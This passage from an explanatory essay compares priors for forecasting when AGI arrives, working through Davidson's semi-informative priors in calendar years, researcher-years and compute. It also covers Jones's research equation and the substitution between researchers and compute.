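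The agreement no longer holds when growth rates change. If cumulative compute grew 40% a year for 70 years and then grows 2.5-fold a year for ten, the chance of a solution in those ten years is 28% when effort is measured in compute, but still 12.5% when it is measured in researcher-years. Davidson's own forecasts also use a low probability for the first trial, which makes the growth rate matter again.

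The starting amount also affects this forecast, whereas the lower limit didn't affect the log-uniform forecast once work had failed. Suppose people have spent 1,000 researcher-years on the problem. The ten-year chance of a solution is 12% if the count starts at one researcher-year and 29% if it starts at 100.

The tail is also extremely thick once growth ends. In one of Davidson's examples, the number of researchers grows 4.3% a year until 2100 and then stays constant, which leaves a 41% chance that AGI takes more than 1.2 million years. Someone who finds that absurd has an upper limit in mind. Davidson recommends a log-uniform prior in that case, because a long-tailed prior consistent with that limit must put a lot of probability near the start.

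### How the yearly chance responds to failure

The three kinds of prior differ most clearly in the chance they give of a solution next year after further failure. In this table, researcher-years keep growing 10% a year. The log-uniform prior has four orders of magnitude remaining, the Pareto prior has α = 0.11, and the cumulative trials began 70 years ago with one virtual success.

| Further years of failure | Log-uniform | Pareto | 1% rises in the cumulative total |
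|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 50 | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| 90 | 15% | 1.0% | 0.6% |

With a log-uniform prior, the chance that a further 1% of effort solves the problem rises as unsuccessful effort accumulates. With a Pareto prior it stays constant, because each researcher-year becomes less promising at the same rate as the number of researcher-years in that 1% grows. With cumulative trials it falls, because failure also lowers the forecaster's estimate of what a further 1% of effort can achieve.

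The forecasts from these three shapes take decades to diverge substantially. Over the next ten years, the chance of a solution is 10% with the log-uniform prior, 10% with the Pareto prior and 12.5% with cumulative trials. Measuring effort in compute instead of researcher-years, while keeping the four orders of magnitude or the exponent of 0.11, changes the ten-year forecast far more than switching among the three shapes does.

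## Davidson's forecast in years, researchers and compute

*Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* is the fullest published attempt to ask one question in several effort measures. Davidson imagines someone who has been in isolation since 1956 and learns each year how much research and computing went into AI, and that nobody has built AGI. Davidson asks what probability this person should give, at the start of 2021, to AGI by the end of 2036. To count as AGI, a system must also cost no more than the people whose work it does.

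Measuring effort in calendar years gives 4%, measuring it in researcher-years gives 8%, and measuring it in compute gives 15%. Davidson's weighted average of these and other possibilities is 8%. The figures use data only up to 2020 and leave out everything known about what AI systems can do. In 2021 Davidson thought this omission made the near-term chances too high, because the best systems were still far from AGI. Systems have improved so much since then that the omission may now make those chances too low.

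### How the forecast works

Davidson treats research as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. With one trial a year since 1956, Laplace's rule puts AGI by 2036 at 20%. Davidson replaces the rule's 50% chance on the first trial with a much lower first-trial probability, 1/N. After n failed trials, the chance that the next one succeeds is:

1 / (N + n/v)

Here v is the number of virtual successes, which controls how quickly failure lowers the chance. When v is 1, the chances of failure in successive trials multiply out to a simple formula. If A trials have failed and B more will take place by the end of 2036, then:

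P(AGI by 2036) = B / (N − 1 + A + B)

Davidson's central value for N is 300. By the end of 2020, research had gone 64 years without success, so the chance of success in the next 16 years is 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2%.

The 1/300 comes from comparing AGI with four kinds of achievement. Davidson gives most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. The eleven examples that succeeded took a median of 75 years. Because this sample leaves out failures, Davidson treats it cautiously and settles on a 25% chance of AGI in the first century of effort, which corresponds to 1/300.

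The other three comparisons carry less weight. Only two past developments, farming and industry, may have changed work and society as much as AGI would, which suggests a yearly chance below 1/130. Scientists in 2020 were pursuing perhaps ten technologies that could transform society, and few of those will arrive in any one decade, which suggests an upper limit of 1/100. About 1 in 170 notable mathematical conjectures is resolved each year, but proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI. Davidson calls all these arguments weak and accepts any value from 1/1000 to 1/100. Varying the chance across that range moves the calendar forecast from 1.5% to 8.9%, more than any other input.

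Davidson chose the number of virtual successes by asking how much a run of failures should lower the estimated probability of success. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 50 trials fail. With one virtual success, the probability for the next trial falls to 1/150. With ten, it falls only to 1/105. With 0.1, it falls to 1/600, which seems too large a drop for an unsurprising run of failures. Davidson favours values between 0.5 and 1. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who reviewed the report, connected this choice to the comparisons above. If AGI closely resembled one group of problems of similar difficulty, a forecaster could be more confident in the initial estimate and use more virtual successes.

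Trials before the start date don't count as failures. Moving the start from 1956 to 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy computers with about the processing power of a human brain, raises the calendar forecast only from 4.2% to 4.8%. For researcher-years, the same change raises the central forecast from 8% to 10% and the highest from 15% to 25%. The start date matters more for faster-growing measures because they contain more failed trials. The number of virtual successes also matters more for these measures. Halving it lowers the calendar forecast by 0.6 percentage points and the researcher-year forecast by 2.1.

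The last input is the definition of a trial. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) notes that the three definitions in effect produce three separate frameworks. To connect them, Davidson needs to know how much research and how much compute are equivalent to one calendar year.

### How much research makes an ordinary year

For researcher-years, Davidson uses the cumulative trials described earlier, where each trial is a 1% rise in the total so far. Their first-trial probability comes from the calendar forecast. Davidson assumes that 1/300 was a reasonable yearly chance for a field growing at an ordinary pace. He takes 4.3% a year as ordinary because the effective number of US researchers grew at that rate from 1930 to 2014. A 4.3% rise in researcher-years therefore counts as one ordinary year of research.

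*Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, Davidson's shorter account, rounds this rate to 4%. A field growing 8% a year then completes about two trials a year, and one growing 12% completes about three. The next table uses the unrounded rate.

| Actual growth in AI researcher-years | Ordinary years of research per calendar year | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.7 | 3.2% |
| 7% | 1.6 | 6.0% |
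| 11% | 2.5 | 7.9% |
| 16% | 3.5 | 9.7% |
| 21% | 4.5 | 11% |

At 11%, the central estimate, the 64 failed years count as 159 ordinary years and the 16 still to come count as 40. The formula then gives 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%.

For a field growing at exactly 4.3% a year, the forecast would match the calendar forecast. The rise from 4% to 8% therefore comes entirely from evidence that AI research has grown faster than research in general. Someone who had expected AI research to grow 11% a year when choosing 1/300 would see no rise.

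Faster growth raises the forecast by less and less, because it multiplies past failures as well as future attempts. However fast the field grew, the chance could not exceed 16/80, or 20%, the figure Laplace's rule gives. Growth affects the forecast only because of the 299 in the formula. When there are far more than 299 trials, the growth rate cancels, as it did for cumulative trials in the earlier comparison of priors.

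Both growth rates are uncertain. Davidson found no direct count of AI researchers over time and relied mainly on the number of peer-reviewed AI papers, which had grown 11.4% a year for two decades. Attendance at the largest conferences grew 21% a year between 2011 and 2018. In another database, publications had grown 9% a year since 1980 but only 3% a year in the most recent decade. The number of papers is also an imperfect measure of effort, since researchers can publish more without working more.

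The ordinary rate is just as debatable. Individual fields have grown at very different rates, and using 8.6%, near the top of their range, lowers the central forecast from 7.9% to 5.1%. The forecast may also count growth twice. The 1/300 figure is based largely on fields that reached ambitious goals. If those fields were growing as fast as AI research, the figure already includes the benefit of fast growth. Davidson says that anyone who suspects this should give more weight to the calendar forecast.

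### How much compute equals a doubling of research

When effort is measured in compute, a trial is a 1% rise in the largest amount of compute anyone has used to develop a single AI system. Davidson would rather have used the total compute in AI research, but it is harder to measure and predict. He sets the first-trial probability using an exchange rate, X, where one doubling of total researcher-years is as likely to produce AGI as X doublings of compute.

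Davidson's estimate of X comes from an OpenAI study of ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a given score 44-fold in seven years, or about 5.5 halvings. If researcher-years were growing 11% a year, they roughly doubled in that time. One doubling of research was therefore equivalent to about 5.5 doublings of compute, and Davidson uses 5 as the central value.

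X may be too low, because researchers also find new uses and designs for AI that don't show up as savings on an old test. It may also be too high, because researchers use compute to run experiments that test algorithms, so some of the 44-fold gain may be due to compute. Davidson also admits that the isolated forecaster shouldn't know about ImageNet at all, and uses it only as a light guide.

Davidson starts his history of compute with the amount one dollar could buy in 1956. By 2020 the price of compute had fallen by 11 orders of magnitude, and OpenAI had spent about $4.6 million on training the language model GPT-3, which took 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The lower price and higher spending together raised compute by 17.7 orders of magnitude. Davidson expected prices to fall another 100-fold by 2036 and considered two levels of spending on the most expensive training run. Compute rises by a further 3.3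 orders of magnitude if that spending reaches $100 million, and by 6.3 if it reaches $100 billion.

The next table converts these rises into ordinary years of research and gives Davidson's forecasts. (The heading over the high-spending results in the report says $100 million, a misprint for $100 billion.)

| X | Ordinary years up to 2020 | Added by 2036, low spending | Chance of AGI | Added by 2036, high spending | Chance of AGI |
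|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 966 | 183 | 13% | 347 | 22% |
| 5 | 193 | 37 | 7.0% | 69 | 13% |
| 10 | 97 | 18 | 4.4% | 35 | 8.1% |

When X is 10 and spending is low, the forecast is 4.4%, almost the same as the 4.2% for calendar years. At that exchange rate, a 52% rise in compute equals one ordinary year of research. Compute on the low path grows 62% a year, so 16 calendar years count as only 18 ordinary years. Counting compute raises the forecast only when compute grows by more each year than the rise that equals one ordinary year.

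X resembles m, the ratio of growth rates used earlier to convert a log-uniform prior from one measure to another. On the low path, the logarithm of compute grows 4.6 times as fast as that of researcher-years. If X were 4.6, the period from 2020 to 2036 would equal the same number of ordinary years under both measures. Davidson's central value for X is 5, so the low path gives similar probabilities for compute (7.0%) and researcher-years (7.9%). On the high path the ratio is 8.7, and an X of 5 gives 13% for compute.

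The ratio of growth rates describes how fast each input grows, while X is the forecaster's opinion about how much each one helps. A forecaster who sets X equal to the ratio only restates the researcher forecast in terms of compute. Any other value of X adds a claim about AI research, and that claim makes the forecasts differ.

The exchange rate affects sceptics' forecasts most, proportionally. With a first-trial probability of 1/50, going from calendar years to compute with X at 1 and high spending roughly doubles the forecast, from 12% to 26%. With 1/3000, the same change raises it about 16-fold, from 0.52% to 8.1%. A sceptic gives each trial such a low chance of success that past failures barely change the estimate, so the chance of AGI is nearly proportional to the number of trials to come.

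### How the compute forecast reached 15%

With X at 5 and equal weight on the two spending paths, the compute forecast is about 10%. If all three measures start in 1956, the forecasts are about 4% for years, 8% for researchers and 10% for compute, a narrower spread than in the headline figures. Davidson gets 15% by averaging the compute forecast with those from three other methods, which use estimates of the computation in living brains.

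Davidson assumes in one compute-based forecast that there is an even chance of AGI by the time a training run uses as much computation as a human brain does by age 30. He puts this at 10^24 FLOP, based on Joe Carlsmith's median estimate that 10^15 FLOP per second would match a brain's performance. In another forecast, he assumes an even chance by 10^41 FLOP, Ajeya Cotra's estimate of all the computation in animal nervous systems throughout evolution. He starts counting at 10^21 FLOP in that forecast, which is enough to run a brain-sized program for about two weeks while its developers fix errors.

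| Method | Low spending | High spending |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange rate with X = 5, from 1956 | 7.0% | 13% |
| Even chance by 10^24 FLOP, from 1956 | 8.9% | 16% |
| Even chance by 10^41 FLOP, from 10^21 FLOP | 13% | 22% |
| Log-uniform from 10^21 to 10^41 FLOP | 15% | 29% |
| Average | 11% | 20% |

The method based on evolution gives a higher chance of AGI than the one based on a single lifetime because of its start date, even though it allows that AGI may need 17 more orders of magnitude of compute. GPT-3 had already used close to 10^24 FLOP. By then, nearly all the attempts that had an even chance of success between them under the lifetime method had failed. The evolution method starts at 10^21 FLOP, so the failures it counts covered only 2.5 orders of magnitude.

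Two of the four methods start this late, and Davidson says their late start accounts for most of the increase from 10% to 15%. Much of the difference between the headline forecasts for researchers and compute therefore comes from the choice of which past failures to count.

### The log-uniform version

The last method is a log-uniform prior on compute. Davidson spreads 80% of the probability evenly over the 20 orders of magnitude from 10^21 to 10^41 FLOP, or 4% per order. He reserves the other 20% for the possibility that AGI needs more compute than evolution did. By 2020, GPT-3 had been trained with 2.5 orders of magnitude more compute than the bottom of this range and was not AGI, which ruled out 10% of the original probability.

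On the low-spending path, compute rises by another 3.3 orders of magnitude by 2036. The prior assigned a 13% probability to AGI arriving in that range and 90% to it not arriving by 2020, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 0.13/0.90, or 15%. On the high-spending path, compute rises by 6.3 orders of magnitude, to which the prior assigned 25%, and the chance is 28%. The report's main text gives 29% for this path, and an appendix gives 28%. This calculation is Cotton-Barratt's formula with a chance p of success before the upper limit, where p starts at 80% and falls to 78% by 2020. Without the 20% set aside for AGI not arriving before that limit, the forecasts would be 19% and 36%.

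A log-uniform prior also avoids a problem with long-tailed priors, which put an extreme share of their probability near the starting point when most of it must fall below an upper limit. If a prior built from trials starts at 10^20 FLOP and must put 90% of its probability below 10^40, more than half falls below 10^23. Raising the 90% to 95% puts more than half below 10^21.

The limits of Davidson's prior on compute come from estimates about brains and evolution, so its width avoids the mistake of copying four orders of magnitude from one measure to another. After GPT-3, 17.5 orders of compute remained below the upper limit. If compute kept growing at the low path's rate, covering them would take 84 years. Researcher-years, growing 11% a year, would rise by 3.8 orders in that time, which is close to the belief in the worked examples that four orders of researcher-years remain. At the high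 path's rate, covering the same compute would take only 44 years, and researcher-years would rise by just 2.0 orders.

Neither rate is likely to last that long. Even at the minimum energy per operation assumed earlier, 10^41 operations would take about half the energy the world consumes in a year. The match with researcher-years also ends once growth in compute slows.

### What the reviewers questioned

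Davidson wrote a long reply to Hájek and Strasser's review about whether AI research is a series of trials. The assumption that every trial has the same chance of success is false, because early attempts had almost no chance until researchers solved other problems. Davidson tested how much this matters with a model in which AGI has several independent parts and researchers must complete all of them. He kept the chance of AGI in the first 100 years at 25% in each version to make the comparison fair.

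With two parts, the calendar forecast rose from 4.2% to 5.4%, and with 100 parts to 6.9%. The forecast rises because the model moves probability from the early years to later ones. A version in which researchers must finish the steps in order gave similar results. These changes are smaller than the differences among the exchange rates, which give forecasts from 8.1% to 22% on the high path.

The model gives similar answers only because the forecaster doesn't know how many parts are finished. Under Laplace's rule, one unfinished part has a 20% chance of being finished by 2036. If a forecaster knew that three independent parts were unfinished, the chance of finishing all three by 2036 would be 0.8%. A forecaster with good evidence about the remaining steps should therefore trust that evidence over any count of years, researchers or compute.

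Robin Hanson's *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) begins by criticizing mathematical papers that scatter their key assumptions, so that readers have to search for them. This matters for the compute forecast, whose simplest version depends on the 1/300, the 4.3% rate of ordinary growth, an exchange rate from an image test, a one-dollar starting point and a guess about spending in 2036. A reader who sees only "15% with compute" can't tell that choices about the start date and human biology affected the result as much as the choice of measure.

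### The largest training runs since 2020

Training compute has grown much faster than in Davidson's low path. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval four- to sixfold). The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 1,700 times as much as GPT-3 used, a rise of 3.2 orders of magnitude in five years. The low path allowed for a rise of 3.3 orders by 2036.

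The true record may be higher, because companies often don't disclose their training compute. Poleg charts the record up to August 2026 in *Frontier training compute* and warns that estimates for recent and undisclosed models may change. If the largest runs have kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4, they now use about 4.2 orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3 did.

Runs as large as GPT-3's have become common. Epoch AI counted 11 models above 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and 81 by 2024. Under Davidson's definition, most of those models add no trials, because only a run that sets a new compute record counts.

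The high path ends at about 6.5 × 10^29 FLOP in 2036, which requires compute to grow 2.5-fold a year, the same as the illustrative rate for compute. Grok 4 arrived about three and a half years ahead of that schedule. If training runs grew fivefold a year, they would reach 6.5 × 10^29 FLOP around the start of 2030.

Growth may slow before then. Epoch AI estimates that longer training runs have provided about a third of the growth in compute since 2018, and that runs longer than about nine months are a poor use of money. On current trends, training runs for leading systems will reach that length around 2027. If the logarithmic growth rate then fell by a third, compute would grow about threefold a year instead of fivefold, and training runs would reach the end of the high path roughly a year later. Companies could make up some of the loss by using more chips.

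This growth has already tested Davidson's forecasts slightly. The log-uniform version gave a 14% chance of AGI somewhere between the compute of GPT-3 and that of Grok 4, and the exchange-rate version with X at 5 gave 7%. AGI's failure to arrive in that range is therefore only weak evidence against either version. The log-uniform version now gives about a 5% chance of AGI in the next order of magnitude of compute, up from 4.4% in 2020. Faster growth in compute has had a larger effect, raising the yearly chance from 0.9% in 2021 on the low path to 3.6% now, with compute growing fivefold a year.

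Calendar years give the opposite trend. Davidson calculated in advance that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, the overall forecast for 2036 would fall from 8.0% to 4.6% under the original growth assumptions. The table updates the separate forecasts to the end of 2026, assuming that AGI has still not arrived, that researcher-years keep growing 11% a year, and that the largest training run rises from Grok 4's compute to the end of the high path by 2036.

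| Measure and method | Chance of AGI by 2036, seen from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Calendar years | 2.6% |
| Researcher-years | 5.0% |
| Compute, exchange rate with X = 5 | 6.1% |
| Compute, log-uniform | 16% |

The two compute forecasts use the same data and the same future growth, but they differ from each other by more than the calendar forecast differs from the exchange-rate one. The exchange-rate forecast is low because of the 1/300, which implies a median difficulty of about 10^33 FLOP, 27 orders of magnitude above what a dollar could buy in 1956. The log-uniform version has a higher median, about 10^33.5 FLOP, but it counts only the failures above 10^21 FLOP and, apart from the 20% set aside, has no long tail beyond evolution's 10^41 FLOP.

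## Arguments for preferring one measure

Davidson gave equal weight to forecasts in calendar years, researcher-years and compute. A forecaster with a good reason to use only one of these measures would not need to average. For example, one input might drive progress, one measure might have a known limit, or historical records might use one measure. Another view is that a consistent forecaster doesn't need to choose.

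### Count the input that produces progress

It seems natural to count whatever makes technology advance. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy develops this argument from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δLA^φ

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects research today. It is positive if earlier discoveries make each researcher more productive and negative if they leave harder problems behind.

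The argument has three premises:

- Technology advances as the equation describes.
- φ is less than 1.
- Every 1% rise in A has the same chance of bringing the solution.

Dividing the equation by A^φ and adding up over the whole past gives A^(1−φ)/(1−φ) = δR, where R is cumulative researcher-years. With the constants gathered into k, this becomes:

A = kR^m, where m = 1/(1−φ)

Each 1% rise in R therefore raises A by a fixed percentage, whatever the value of R. If φ is 0.5, for example, m is 2 and A rises by 2.01%. So if equal percentage rises in A have equal chances of success, equal percentage rises in researcher-years do too. The forecaster doesn't need to know φ, because A varies as a power of R and the exponent m cancels.

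Historical growth rates are evidence that φ is below 1. Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate of technology, δLA^(φ−1). If φ were 1, that rate would be proportional to the number of researchers. In the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology grew at a roughly constant rate, so each further percentage rise in technology must have become harder to achieve.

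Jones's equation doesn't account for researchers sometimes duplicating one another's work. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) uses a more general version in which doubling the research input can make progress less than twice as fast. If research grows steadily, A is still a power of cumulative research, so the conclusion holds.

The premise about equal proportional rises in A is harder to defend. It spreads belief evenly over log A, so the argument assumes an even spread on one log scale to establish an even spread on another. Davidson acknowledges that equal absolute rises in A might instead have the same chance of success. If φ is 0, so that A is proportional to R, and four orders of magnitude remain, spreading belief evenly over A gives a 0.016% chance of a solution in the next ten years, compared with 10% for spreading it evenly over log A.

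Davidson rejects the alternative partly because impressive breakthroughs don't seem to become more frequent with each successive 1% rise in technology. This is some evidence, but it concerns breakthroughs in general rather than the difficulty of a single problem. He also argues that the alternative concentrates probability in too few orders of magnitude for someone who is deeply uncertain. But that is the usual reason for a log-uniform prior, and it applies equally well to researcher-years without Jones's equation.

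It is also unclear what a 1% rise in technology means. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that the level of technology, A, "has no natural units". A log-uniform prior stays log-uniform if A is multiplied by a constant or raised to a power, but not under other changes of scale. For example, progress in chess programs can be measured by the rise in their rating or by the fall in the compute needed to play at a given strength. If every halving of the compute adds the same number of rating points, the rating rises with the logarithm of efficiency, and a prior can't be log-uniform in both.

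Erdil and colleagues suggest choosing a form of A that grows exponentially when research inputs do. This criterion would favour efficiency over the rating if efficiency grew exponentially. It helps identify which index fits the equation, but doesn't establish that the same percentage rise in that index is always equally likely to be when an unsolved problem is solved.

### The same argument for compute

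The derivation also works with compute in place of researchers. Davidson replaces L with the yearly increase in the compute of the largest AI project so far, and finds that A is a power of that compute. A forecaster can therefore use the same three premises to defend either measure.

Both versions can fit the same history while the two inputs grow at steady rates. If one input suddenly grew faster and the other did not, the response of A could show which one mattered, but in practice the data are often too weak. Erdil and colleagues report that, in many cases, no measure of research input predicts progress significantly better than assuming that research input has no effect. This means that a short, noisy record can't reliably identify the right input, not that research is useless.

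A forecaster who measures effort by counting researchers still has to decide which ones to count. In a new field, a narrow count can grow much faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base. Tadepalli estimates that research labour at leading AI laboratories grows about 2.4-fold a year, based largely on staff numbers since late 2022. With four orders of magnitude of effort remaining, that rate gives a 93% chance of a solution within ten years, compared with 10% if researcher-years grow 10% a year. The choice between counting researchers at a few companies and counting those in the whole field can therefore matter almost as much as the choice between researchers and compute.

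Counting people also assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If only total research labour mattered, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and a forecaster who agrees should not expect a growing headcount to solve every kind of problem.

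### When progress needs both researchers and compute

Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and the compute is of little use without ideas to test. A simple way to combine the two is a weighted product:

E = R^a C^(1−a)

E is combined effort, R is cumulative researcher-years, C is cumulative compute, and a is the weight on researchers. Taking logarithms shows that the growth rate of E is the weighted average of the other two:

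g_E = a g_R + (1−a) g_C

With equal weights and the illustrative growth rates, g_E is (0.095 + 0.916)/2, or 0.506. If four orders of magnitude of combined effort remain, the chance of a solution within ten years is 5.06/9.21, or 55%.

Published models use different weights. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives cognitive labour a weight of 0.7, because labour accounts for about 70% of research and development spending. The other 0.3 covers all physical labour and capital, of which compute is only a part. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) also combines labour and capital as a weighted product, with weights calculated from 2017 data. For AI software, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt that gives labour a weight of 0.55 and research compute 0.45.

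| Weight on researchers | Weight on compute | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 37% |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 55% |
| 0 | 1 | 99% |

Anyone who combines the inputs must still choose a range. With equal weights, combined effort takes 18 years to grow by four orders of magnitude. In that time, researcher-years would rise only 5.7-fold, while compute would rise by 7.2 orders of magnitude. Someone who believes that four orders of magnitude of researcher-years remain should reject this forecast, even if equal weights look reasonable.

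Measuring effort in money may be a simpler way to combine researchers and compute, since money pays for both. However, Erdil and colleagues warn that doubling the spending in a large field may not buy twice as much research, because the extra demand raises prices. Dividing spending by wages corrects for some of this, but not if the additional researchers are less productive than the existing ones. Falling compute prices have the opposite effect, making growth in spending understate growth in compute.

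### How well one input replaces the other

A weighted product assumes that enough compute can make up for any shortage of researchers. With equal weights, doubling the compute exactly offsets halving the researcher-years. Economists use a more general formula when they don't want to assume this:

E = [aR^ρ + (1−a)C^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Here R and C are multiples of their present values. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily one input replaces the other. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ%.

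When σ is 1, the formula reduces to the weighted product. When σ is 0, neither input can replace the other, and the scarcer one limits progress. The slower-growing input eventually sets the growth rate of effort if σ is below 1, and the faster-growing input does if σ is above 1.

The next table starts from equal weights and keeps four orders of magnitude of combined effort remaining.

| Elasticity, σ | Chance within ten years |
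|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.61 | 22% |
| 0.83 | 38% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2.58 | 87% |

With σ at 0.61, combined effort initially grows 66% a year, but growth slows to about 10% after ten years. By then there is so much compute per researcher that adding more hardly helps.

The direct evidence on σ in AI research is contradictory. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to compare each laboratory's compute per employee with wages relative to the price of compute. Compute per employee rose so much as compute became cheaper that they estimated σ at 2.58, which implies that compute and labor are good substitutes.

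Their other estimate assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the leading models, so the relevant input is research compute divided by the compute used to train those models. Training runs grew so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, but laboratories did not replace experiments with staff. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that experiments and researchers can't replace each other.

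Whitfill and Wu have only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Their staff numbers include people who do no research. They also assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments a company can run each year, so it especially undermines the estimate near zero.

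The difference between the two versions matters for the choice of measure even if neither estimate is right. If research compute and training compute both grow 2.5-fold a year, a laboratory can run no more frontier-sized experiments next year than this year. Counting experiments instead of operations can therefore change compute from the fastest-growing input to the slowest.

Tadepalli uses 0.61 as a central value for σ, taken from an Epoch AI model of automation, with a range from 0 to 0.83. Models of this kind draw on estimates of how capital and labour replace each other in the wider economy. Tadepalli's model includes the compute that runs AI systems doing research tasks but leaves out the compute needed for experiments. The 0.61 figure therefore can't resolve the conflict between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates.

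Even with detailed records from one company, analysts can disagree about which input produced its progress. METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's AI research to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Allowing for that extra compute reduces AI's share to less than half.

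For a problem like AGI, I think the case for including both inputs is strong. But plausible values of σ give chances of solving it within ten years from 10% to 87%, so counting what produces progress still doesn't settle the forecast.

### Use the measure with a known limit

A log-uniform prior needs an upper limit, and forecasters can at least try to estimate one for compute. Repeating evolution's computation, which Ajeya Cotra put at 10^41 FLOP, might produce an AI comparable to humans. No similar estimate exists for the researcher-years needed. If AGI can't require more than 10^41 FLOP, and probability should be spread evenly over the orders of magnitude up to that limit, compute looks like the right measure.

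However, the limit applies to only one method. That a search modelled on evolution would succeed with 10^41 FLOP is little evidence about whether a different method would succeed with 10^30. Neural networks might improve, then level off without producing AGI, however much compute they used. The evolutionary limit would still be correct, but there would be no reason to expect success with neural networks at every order of magnitude below it.

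Learning an upper limit on the compute needed can therefore leave the chance of an early solution unchanged. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that a low-compute method will work within five more orders of magnitude of compute, 50% that the solution will need between five and twelve orders, and 30% that it will need more than twelve. New evidence then shows that a high-compute method would certainly work with twelve. Ruling out the last 30% and scaling up the rest would raise the chance of a low-compute solution from 20% to 29%. But if the evidence is irrelevant to the low-compute method, that method's chance should stay at 20%, and the whole 30% should move to the middle range.

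Defenders of the even spread can reply that scaling up the remaining probabilities is reasonable for someone who knows nothing except the limit. Someone who has no idea how much steel a planned bridge needs, then learns that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons, can sensibly rule out larger amounts and become more confident in all the smaller ones. Computer scientists also often find much faster solutions to problems that have very slow ones, so a high limit is some evidence that a faster method exists.

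This reply works for the bridge because the person has no separate opinion about different designs, but AI forecasters usually have opinions about particular methods. They should keep those opinions when they learn about a limit, unless the new evidence also affects those opinions.

Near-term forecasts also depend much less on the limit than on the measure, so knowing the limit is less valuable than it seems. Training Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 14.3 orders of magnitude below a limit of 10^41. If AGI must arrive within that range, a log-uniform prior gives each order of magnitude a 7.0% chance. Raising the limit a thousandfold lowers the chance for the next order of magnitude to 5.8%, and lowering it a thousandfold raises the chance to 8.8%.

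A forecaster who sets an upper limit in compute can still use a log-uniform prior in researcher-years. If the limit is 10^41 FLOP, the forecaster can estimate when compute will reach it and how many researcher-years people will have worked by then. That total can be the prior's upper limit.

The two priors can share a limit and still give different forecasts. Suppose the largest training run grows 2.5-fold a year for five years and 50% a year afterwards, reaching 10^41 FLOP after 75 years in total. A log-uniform prior over compute then gives a 14% chance of AGI in the first five years. If researcher-years grow steadily throughout, a log-uniform prior over researcher-years gives 6.7%. Evidence about evolution can't show which forecast is better.

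Another mistake is to treat the most effort people can put into a problem as the most it could require. Suppose total effort can never exceed 10,000 times the present amount, but the problem might need up to 100 million times the present amount. The prior then covers eight orders of magnitude, and half its probability lies beyond the effort people can supply. If researcher-years grow 10% a year, the chance of a solution within ten years is 5.2%. Treating the limit on effort as a limit on difficulty would double that to 10%, because it assumes that the problem can be solved with the effort available.

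### Use the measure in the historical record

One argument for preferring a measure is that records of solved problems use it, which lets a forecaster test the prior against them. If the records show how many years earlier projects took, the forecaster can count years and apply the same success rate to a new project. If they give researcher-years or dollars, the forecaster can use those instead. The argument assumes that the old problems resemble the new one and that their difficulty follows the same pattern in the recorded measure.

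However, the old fields also grew, each at its own rate. Davidson's successful examples took a median of 75 years. If research in those fields grew 4.3% a year, the rate Davidson treats as ordinary, their cumulative research would have risen 24-fold in that time. A new field growing 10% a year would match that rise in 33 years. If the old fields instead grew 8.6% a year, near the top of the range for individual fields, the new field would need 65 years.

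The same historical median could mean 33, 65 or 75 years for the new field. The 75-year figure is right only if elapsed time matters and growth in research does not. A forecaster who adjusts for growth needs a record of how research grew in each old field as well as how long each problem took.

Those records are hard to assemble. Erdil and colleagues describe how the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues tried to match progress in various technologies to the research behind it. The falling price of light looked like a promising case, but generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to it, and the economists didn't know how to build a series that captured all the relevant research. They left out that case and others with the same problem.

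Gaps in the historical record bias it towards measures of effort that are easy to count. A project's start and end dates are easy to look up, but adding up the useful work from several neighbouring fields takes judgement. Patent counts are also unreliable, because a change in the law can raise the number of filings without any change in research. The most commonly recorded measure may therefore have little to do with how problems get solved.

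There were no digital computers before 1940, so many problems were solved without compute, and their difficulty can't be placed on a logarithmic scale of FLOP. A forecaster who relies on history has to measure effort in years or researchers for most comparisons, even if compute will matter more for the next problem.

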